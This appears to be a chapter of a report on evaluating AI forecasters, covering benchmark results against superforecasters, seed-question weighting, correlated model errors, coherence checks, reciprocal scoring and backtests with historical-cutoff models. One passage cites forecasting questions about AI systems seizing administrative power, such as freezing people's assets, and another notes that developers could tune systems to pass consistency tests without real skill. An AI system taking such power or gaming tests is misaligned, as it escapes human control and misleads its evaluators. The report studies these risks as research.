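Newer versions of a model are not reliably better. With long reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, below GPT-5.1 and about level with the much older o3, although luck could explain differences of this size. When a company replaces a version, the analyst therefore has to score the new one instead of relying on the old record. Repeating the twenty glacier seed questions would cost $160, at $8 per question, but they can be reused only while the measurements remain unpublished. Public records can also mix several forecasters under one name, because Metaculus lets competitors update their bots during a season.

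No current AI system has a track record on long-range forecasts. ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts at eight horizons from seven days to ten years, but the ten-year forecasts made in 2025 will not resolve until 2035.

### The short-range record in late 2026

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and the other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are consistent with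 equal accuracy but don't establish it, and the institute cautions that the systems' confidence intervals overlap widely.

Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The last column below converts each season's average score into that ratio.

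| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability as a share of professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer result is less precise than it looks, because its p-value implies that the true difference could be about six points in either direction. Four individual professionals also still beat every bot.

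The bots' results also test whether selecting forecasters by score works on held-out questions. Metaculus picked its ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the teams on a separate set. The selected ten scored −0.26, while the pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so earlier scores identified better forecasters. But they did not distinguish the best bots from the good ones. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5, teams of two to ten all scored around −2, and larger teams did worse.

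People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, and a system from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the next Cup. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close. He has been working with Preseen, so he is not neutral, but these Cup results support him.

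### The human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. ForecastBench compares forecasts by today's AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams of them do better than individuals.

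Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the AI systems answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent warns that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

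The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Metaculus avoids most of this problem because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The professionals led by a large margin in some seasons through mid-2025 but not in spring or summer 2026, although Good Judgment says they lead by a large margin in every competition.

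The objection therefore weakens ForecastBench's claim of parity more than it weakens the general conclusion that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

### Systems that see the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters a price from ten days before each market question's deadline, and a system can score respectably by repeating it. Good Judgment points to the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. They matched exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

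In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalyzed 423,396 resolved forecasts to see how much forecasters had added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

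Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with scores of 76.6 and 75.6. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them without the correction. Both then beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Because the superforecasters had also seen the market prices, copying the prices cannot explain why Cassi's system scored about as well as they did, although it may explain much of the score of weaker systems.

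Other evidence suggests that AI forecasters can add information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. A test by the Financial Times was less encouraging. According to Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

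No liquid market prices sea level in 2100, so a forecaster that scores well on the seed questions by reading market prices would lose that advantage on the target question. The analyst should either withhold prices on the seed questions or add to the panel a forecaster that only repeats them. A system that fails to beat this forecaster has shown little skill beyond repeating prices.

The record also covers very short horizons. Questions in Metaculus's spring tournament opened and resolved between January and May 2026. The ForecastBench questions that have resolved mostly had the shortest horizons. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so their outcomes were already nearly settled. The horizon of a forecast for 2100 is about 300 times as long as that of a three-month question.

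### Weighting models by exam scores

In July 2026, Zheng and Zhang adapted Cooke's approach to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They used MMLU, which has four-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten choices. Each model gave a probability for every choice. Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets, and repeated this with five random splits.

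A model's score in a subject is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. Its weight is

w = exp(score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all models.

Since the exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, each model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to correct answers. A model with a mean of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one with a mean of 0.4. One confident mistake can greatly reduce a model's weight. A model that assigns 95% to the correct answer on nineteen questions and 0.1% on the twentieth has a geometric mean of 0.67, so it gets less weight than a model that assigns 75% to the correct answer every time.

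Unlike the Classical Model, this rule has no p-value, no separate information score and no cut-off, so every model keeps some weight. The weights also do not become more extreme as the number of seeds grows. Cooke's rule gave forecaster A about thirty times B's weight after twenty glaciers, which would be an unusually large ratio under Zheng and Zhang's rule. Zheng and Zhang's weights vary by subject, while the Classical Model normally calculates calibration from all the seeds.

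The table shows the share of target questions that each method answered correctly.

| Panel | Exam | Equal averaging | Log-score weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models | MMLU | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three similar models | MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven unequal models | MMLU | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven unequal models | MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

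Weighting made little difference among three leading models of similar ability, especially on the easier exam. It helped more when Zheng and Zhang added four other models of varying ability, because equal averaging then gave the weaker ones too much influence. On MMLU-Pro, though, the weighted panel of seven was no more accurate than its best member or the weighted panel of three. It did make fewer confident mistakes than its best member, giving a wrong answer a probability above 70% on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3%.

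Most of the gain on MMLU-Pro came without subject-specific weights. Giving each of the seven models one weight for all subjects raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.0%. That helps analysts with long-range targets, who rarely have enough seeds to weight each topic separately. Zheng and Zhang also added artificial experts that answered at random, always picked the same option or were confidently wrong. The weighted panel was more robust to them than the other methods.

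But exam questions, unlike forecasts, already have answers, and a model with broad knowledge can be nearly certain of most of them. Some of the answers may have been in the training data. The seed and target questions also came at random from the same subject, which gave good performance on the seeds the best chance of carrying over to the targets. The results show that scores can be used to identify weak models on a panel, but not whether they can be used to identify the model with the better theory of ice sheets.

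### Rerunning expert panels with language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) came closer to the problem of long-range forecasts. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, read a summary of the others' answers, and revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with five copies of one language model, each told to play a different specialist, and used another copy as the mediator.

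The panels were first tested on quantities with known answers, taken from three tests of how well AI agents perform hacking tasks. One agent's success rate was hidden, and the panel estimated it from the remaining rates and from descriptions of the agents and tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining rates.

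These best guesses are good, but the ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for plausible ranges without specifying a probability, and they warn against reading them as confidence intervals. The Classical Model requires that probability. If these had been 90% ranges, with misses split evenly between high and low, a model whose ranges contained 80% of the answers to twenty seed questions would get a calibration score of 0.62. With 40% inside, the score would be about one in 700,000. The correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on the best guesses.

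The hacking tests also mostly required the models to interpolate. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three, so the models had been using what they knew about particular agents. One of the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the briefing, which required the models to extrapolate, as a forecast for 2100 does.

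Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the 2018 ice-sheet survey with a panel of GPT-5.1 and a panel of Claude Opus 4.1. The panelists' roles included a specialist in Greenland's glaciers, an Antarctic geophysicist and a computer modeler. Lorenz and Fritz weighted the panelists equally and did not use seed scores to choose among them. For 2050 with high warming, both panels had a median of about 6.5 cm, roughly half the human median of 12 cm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Claude's was closer to the human median. The two models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

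The gap for 2050 may be smaller than it appears. Bamber and colleagues' supplement gives a performance-weighted median of 8 cm for the same year and warming, excluding continued ice loss at the 2000–2010 rate. That rate would add about 4 cm by 2050, so the human figure of 12 cm may include it. If the models' figure does not, their median was only about a fifth below the experts'. The difference between 8 cm and 12 cm could also come from which experts Lorenz and Fritz included.

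The human survey may itself be wrong, and the original results appeared in 2019, so both models may have learned them in training. The factor of 2.6 is more informative for an analyst. Two models that gave nearly the same answer for 2050 gave very different ones for 2300, and an analyst could not use good results on the hacking tests to choose between them.

Adding observations published after 2018 to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28%. As Lorenz and Fritz point out, this is a cheap way to update an old study, but GPT-5.1 may already have seen those observations, because its training data ran to September 2024. If so, the analyst's choice of what to put in the prompt changed a forecast for the distant future by up to 28%. An analyst should finalize the briefing before scoring the seeds and use an equally detailed one for the target.

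### Models that fail together

Averaging helps most when forecasters make unrelated errors. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The effective number of forecasters is therefore n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 and hardly changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably leaked. For people, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows what such correlations would mean for a sea-level estimate if each forecaster's typical error were 10 cm.

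| Forecasters averaged | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 3 | 5.8 cm | 6.8 cm | 9.2 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 5.3 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 100 | 1.0 cm | 4.6 cm | 8.8 cm |

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.18 independent forecasters, and no number of additional models would raise this above 1.3.

The correlation between the three models' errors overstates how much their reasoning has in common, though Spiro calls them a single oracle with noise. Suppose every event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters independently say 30% or 70% at random. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both are measured against the same unpredictable outcomes. The figures for people come from other research, which may have used questions with less unavoidable uncertainty. Better evidence of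 a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

Exam questions avoid the problem of unpredictable outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

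The problem may grow as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a paper on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. It also cites a study in which taking the median of thirty attempts by the same model helped weak models a great deal but did not help the strongest. Repeated attempts average out random errors, and strong models make few of them.

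Giving one model several roles does not help much either. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a survey on how AI might change ransomware attacks. In the first round, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panelists read the mediator's summary, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An analyst who saw only the final round of a single-model panel could mistake the small gap between roles for strong agreement among specialists.

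Models from different companies can also misread a question in the same way. One question in the ransomware survey asked how much victims pay if they pay at all. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panelists and four of the five Claude panelists started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody paid. Reading the models' explanations exposed this mistake, which comparing the two models would not have done. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

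### Choosing models that differ

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely substitute for the other.

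The explanation is a simple identity for squared error:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

If two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.10 from the average of 70%, so the second term is 0.01 and the combined error is 0.09. More disagreement helps only if it raises the members' average error by less than it raises the second term. Forecasts of 50% and 90% disagree more, but their combined error is also 0.09, because the members' average error rises to 0.13 and the second term to 0.04.

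Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 possible teams and to measure its score, and they reported no confidence intervals. Grok 4's advantage may therefore be smaller on new questions. The researchers treat the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact numbers, but confirming even the ranking would require a held-out test.

The Classical Model's weights don't account for correlation between forecasters. Each forecaster's weight depends on its own scores, so anyone can increase a model's influence by adding near-copies of it to the panel. In the glacier example with a design effect of 2, B had 32% of the weight, and the combined probability that the ice sheets would add more than a meter by 2100 was 20%. Suppose the analyst adds two forecasters that use B's model with slightly different prompts and give the same answers. B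 and these two forecasters together get 59% of the weight, and the combined probability rises to 32% without any new evidence about ice.

The analyst can prevent this by averaging forecasters that share a model before applying the weights, which brings the probability back to 20%. If the two additions came from other companies but had errors as correlated as those Spiro measured, a rough correction would count the three as 1.18 forecasters and give a combined probability of 22%. This correction requires an estimate of the correlation, which twenty seeds provide only imprecisely. If the true correlation were 0.2, estimates from different sets of twenty would typically be off by about 0.2. The correlation may also differ at long horizons, as the two models' agreement about 2050 and disagreement about 2300 suggest.

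## Testing a long-range forecast before its date arrives

Two AI forecasters can score equally well on the seed questions and still give different forecasts for 2100. An analyst can get some evidence before then from four other checks. They can ask about earlier events that should change the forecast, test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, score forecasters against one another, or run the whole exercise on a model whose training data ends in 1930.

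### Intermediate questions

An intermediate question asks about an event due in one to five years that would make the long-range outcome more or less likely. Like a seed question, it tests how good a forecaster is, but its answer also provides evidence about the long-range outcome.

In the running example, forecaster A gives a 5% probability that the ice sheets will add more than a meter to sea level by 2100, and forecaster B gives 50%. Suppose the analyst asks whether Thwaites Glacier will flow at least 20% faster in 2030 than in 2026. Each forecaster states how likely this speed-up is if the ice sheets are going to add more than a meter, and how likely it is if they are not. A says 40% and 10%. A's overall probability of a speed-up is therefore

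0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.115.

Bayes' rule then gives A's new forecast for 2100. The probability of more than a meter becomes 17% (0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.115) if the glacier speeds up and 3% (0.05 × 0.60 ÷ 0.885) if it does not. The analyst should record all these numbers in 2026 so that anyone can apply them in 2031, when forecaster A will probably be out of use.

This mechanical update is only a starting point, because scientists will have learned much else about the ice sheets by 2031. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can check, as the table shows.

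| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than a meter by 2100 | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of a speed-up if so | 40% | 15% |
| Probability of a speed-up if not | 10% | 8% |
| Overall probability of a speed-up | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| New forecast for 2100 after a speed-up | 17% | 65% |
| New forecast for 2100 without one | 3% | 48% |

A and B give the speed-up the same overall probability, so they will get the same score whether or not it happens, even though one of them is badly wrong about 2100. The question can separate them only if their overall probabilities differ. If B agreed with A's 40% and 10%, B's overall probability would be 25%, compared with A's 11.5%. A speed-up would then favor B by a factor of 2.2 (0.25/0.115), and no speed-up would favor A by a factor of 1.2 (0.885/0.75). Either result would be modest but direct evidence about their disagreement over 2100.

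An analyst will usually want several such questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends events that are strongly related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related to one another. Three questions about Thwaites Glacier would mostly repeat the same evidence, so the second question might be about Greenland instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good intermediate questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that person's forecast. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters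 then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecasts.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the long-range forecast. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore ranks low. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

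The best question due by 2030 was about AI systems taking over administrative power, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. It had only 3.55% of the maximum possible value, and the best question from the forecasting sites had 0.28%. The superforecasters therefore expected to be about as uncertain in 2030 as they were at the time of the study, whichever of these questions they followed.

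These figures measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, not whether those changes would be justified. A forecaster who overreacts to news will make every question look informative. In 2030, when the existential risk tournament's next questions also resolve, McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters update as they said they would. That check would not test the connection between the events and extinction.

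The choice of questions also depends on whom the analyst asks. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly chose questions about alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend), while skeptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. An event that only one side regards as evidence will do little to resolve their disagreement. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public version with the question about 2100, four of the indicators, and pairs of conditional questions that connect them.

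Governments can also use intermediate questions to decide when to reconsider a policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends choosing in advance which events will trigger a review. One of its examples is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would require planners to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. This is less demanding than applying Bayes' rule, because planners only have to agree that the event would matter.

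### Probabilities that fit together

An analyst can run a coherence test without new information about the world, by asking a forecaster several related questions and checking whether the answers could all be right. For example, an event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2060, because anything that happens by 2060 has also happened by 2100.

Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that stays the same every year. If the yearly probability is *f* and the years are independent, the probability of at least one event in *T* years is

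1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A yearly risk of 1% gives a cumulative risk of 9.6% over 10 years, 22.2% over 25 and 63.4% over 100. Adding the yearly risks would give 100% for the century, and averaging them would give 1%.

The formula also works in reverse. The table shows the constant yearly risk implied by each of the average forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1997.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Implied yearly risk | Other forecasters | Implied yearly risk |
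|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' averages are close to what a constant risk would produce. The other forecasters gave 13% for the first decade. If the risk were the same in every decade, it would reach 75% over the century, but they gave 42%.

But a falling yearly risk need not be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The correct forecasts are then 9% for ten years and 43% for a century, which imply yearly risks of 1.0% and 0.6%. The implied risk falls because every peaceful decade makes the lower figure more plausible. Averaging the forecasts of several people who each believe in a different constant risk has the same effect. The analyst should therefore ask for an explanation when answers depart from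 the formula, and reject them outright only if they break a rule of probability.

On nuclear proliferation and borders, people's 10- and 25-year forecasts differed by an average of 8 percentage points from those the formula gives when applied to their own five-year forecasts. Simple addition fitted worse, with a difference of 10 points. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts too little.

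Proliferation specialists followed the formula most closely and were also the more accurate group on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues take this as support for a connection between coherence and accuracy. The support is thin because it rests on one contrast between two groups, and across both topics specialists did not follow the formula significantly better than non-specialists.

Incoherence can improve the score of a forecaster whose first estimate was bad. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% probability that a country will build a nuclear weapon within five years. One follows the formula and gives 97% for 25 years, while the other barely adjusts and gives 60%. If the country never builds one, their Brier scores on the 25-year forecast are 0.94 and 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the less coherent forecaster does much better.

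Language models are easy to test for consistency because they can answer thousands of related questions without remembering the earlier ones. One way to measure an inconsistency is to calculate the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives an event a 30% probability of happening by 2060 and a 20% probability by 2100, a trader could sell the model a $1 bet on 2060 for 30 cents, buy the same bet on 2100 for 20 cents, and be guaranteed at least 10 cents.

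*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of test. The program generates related questions, such as a question and its opposite, and calculates how much a trader could gain from inconsistencies in the answers. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early sign of a weak forecaster, but the evidence comes from short-range questions, and the correlation may largely arise because better models are better at both consistency and prediction.

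A developer could also easily build a forecaster that passes consistency tests without any information about the subject. The program could pick any yearly risk and apply the formula. Yearly risks of 0.01% and 10% give equally coherent forecasts for the century, of about 1% and almost 100%. Once developers adjust their systems to pass these tests, a good result will be even weaker evidence of accuracy.

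### Scoring against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Predictions closer to that median earn larger prizes. The organizer can then score forecasts about 2100 within days.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains when rewarding forecasters for matching each other should lead them to report their honest best guesses. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by all doing careful research and saying 500 million, but also by all doing a quick search and saying 100 million, or by all doing nothing and saying zero. If everyone knows that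 at least one of them will always research carefully, and believes that careful research leads to one answer, then careful research is the only way to win.

The method's mathematical model treats each forecaster's research as a signal equal to the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. A forecaster has no better estimate of the other team's average than this signal, so reporting it is the best strategy. The method can work because, in the model, errors cancel across a large team and leave the other team's average close to the truth.

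For the first experiment, Karger and colleagues recruited members of the public in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after exclusions. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second could win a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table shows errors relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, and more negative numbers are better.

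| Group | Median forecasts only | All five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups performed almost identically on the main measure, which used only the median forecasts (p = 0.40). Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when Karger and colleagues included the other quantiles (p = 0.03). Both scored groups did better than the unscored group, so trying to match good forecasters does seem to encourage real effort. But the forecasts covered less than four weeks, and the panel they tried to match was already known to be skilled.

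The second study was closer to a real policy problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under thirteen possible policies, including a national mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

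The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement about the policies is therefore weak evidence that they were right. Karger and colleagues found later research that supported some of the ranking, such as the low ranks of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy, was weaker.

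In a survey after the tournament, seven of nineteen respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The average difference they described was small, but forecasters have an incentive to match the other team.

### Why similar models would score well

The assumption of independent errors fails for a panel of similar AI models. Suppose the ice sheets will raise sea level by 80 cm by 2100, but the scientific papers in every model's training data leave out an important process. Most of the models forecast about 45 cm, and the two teams' medians differ by 1 cm. Nearly every model gets an excellent reciprocal score even though its forecast is about 35 cm too low. A model that correctly forecast 80 cm would get the worst score.

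All three models that Spiro tested shared an error of this kind, overestimating how often events would happen. The test provides almost no information when the forecasters are copies of a single model, because each copy can predict the other team's median by giving its own answer.

Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, which is that someone with private information may ignore it because the other team probably does not have it. Their solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of a model that search the web in the same way are more like one person, so the chance that they all miss the article stays close to 90%.

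An analyst could reduce the problem by putting AI models on one team and people on the other, or at least by separating models that share training data or a developer. The analyst could also measure reciprocal scores on seed questions, whose answers show whether forecasters who match the other team are also accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating reciprocal scores warily until they have passed such tests. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform that would use both peer predictions and interim indicators to score forecasts for 2050. It would label those scores provisional, which seems right.

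### Backtests over decades

The most direct check is to have a model forecast a date that has already passed but is decades after its training data ends. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1931 can forecast events in 1955, and the analyst can score the forecasts today. An ordinary model is unsuitable because it may already know what happened. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work, and El Lahib and colleagues found that date filters on web searches let later information through.

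Several groups have now built suitable models. The table compares five of them, using tests from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). The fourth column shows how often a version tuned to answer questions correctly described and dated events from before its cutoff. The last column shows the untuned version's score on an easy school science test, where guessing would give about 25%.

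| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30.3% |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a model trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists other models with historical cutoffs. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so the earliest could already be tested on forecasts 25 years ahead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. It also notes that MonadGPT, a modern model with additional training on old text, has no real cutoff.

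So far, researchers have mostly measured how surprising descriptions of later events are to models trained on old text, as talkie's developers did. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprise began to rise around their training cutoff for the old-text models and stayed higher afterwards, but it stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

This shows that the cutoffs are mostly real, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill, partly because the test includes no comparable events that never happened. The Decoder reports that talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely, but one such answer is little evidence of its forecasting skill, since a sensible forecaster in 1930 might have thought the same.

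No one seems to have published a scored set of probability forecasts from these models. Luo and colleagues mention this only as a possible future use. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes Talkie's developers, who plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens as the horizon lengthens.

A backtest could address the gap in the human evidence. An analyst could ask several models trained only on old text for quantiles of the same quantities in 1935 and 1955, such as populations, harvests and steel production. The 1935 answers would serve as seeds, and the 1955 answers would show whether the best short-range forecasters were still the best at 25 years. However, this would be only one trial of history. The Depression and the Second World War affected most of these quantities together, so a hundred questions might be equivalent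 to only a few independent ones.

### How later text gets in

The training data for old-text models can also include later text. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library's records sometimes gave the year a journal began instead of the year of the volume. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had therefore passed the filter. Modern library stamps, editors' notes and web addresses can also get into the training data. For example, TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google."

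Modern ideas and vocabulary can also enter an old-text model when it is trained to answer questions, because developers often use a modern model to write the example answers or grade the replies. Talkie could name the US president in 1936 despite its cutoff of 1930. To keep modern material out, Luo and colleagues used only answers built from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of common function words.

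In their tests, no model correctly described and dated more than 0.1% of events from after its cutoff. When the date was ignored, the highest figure was 0.9%, for talkie. These figures probably understate leakage, because the models fail to recall most of what they have read. Talkie met the looser standard for only 53.3% of events from before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally well, about 1.7% of the later events had leaked. The same calculation gives 3% for the tuned TypewriterLM in the table. These estimates are rough, partly because a model can sometimes guess what an event was from its description. Even a single leak about a war or a new technology could improve many forecasts.

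### What a small model says about a large one

Talkie is the strongest model in the table, but it is far behind current ones. On a test of common sense it scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL (48.8%), a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many parameters. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the tuned version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Gemini may have benefited from later books about the period, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

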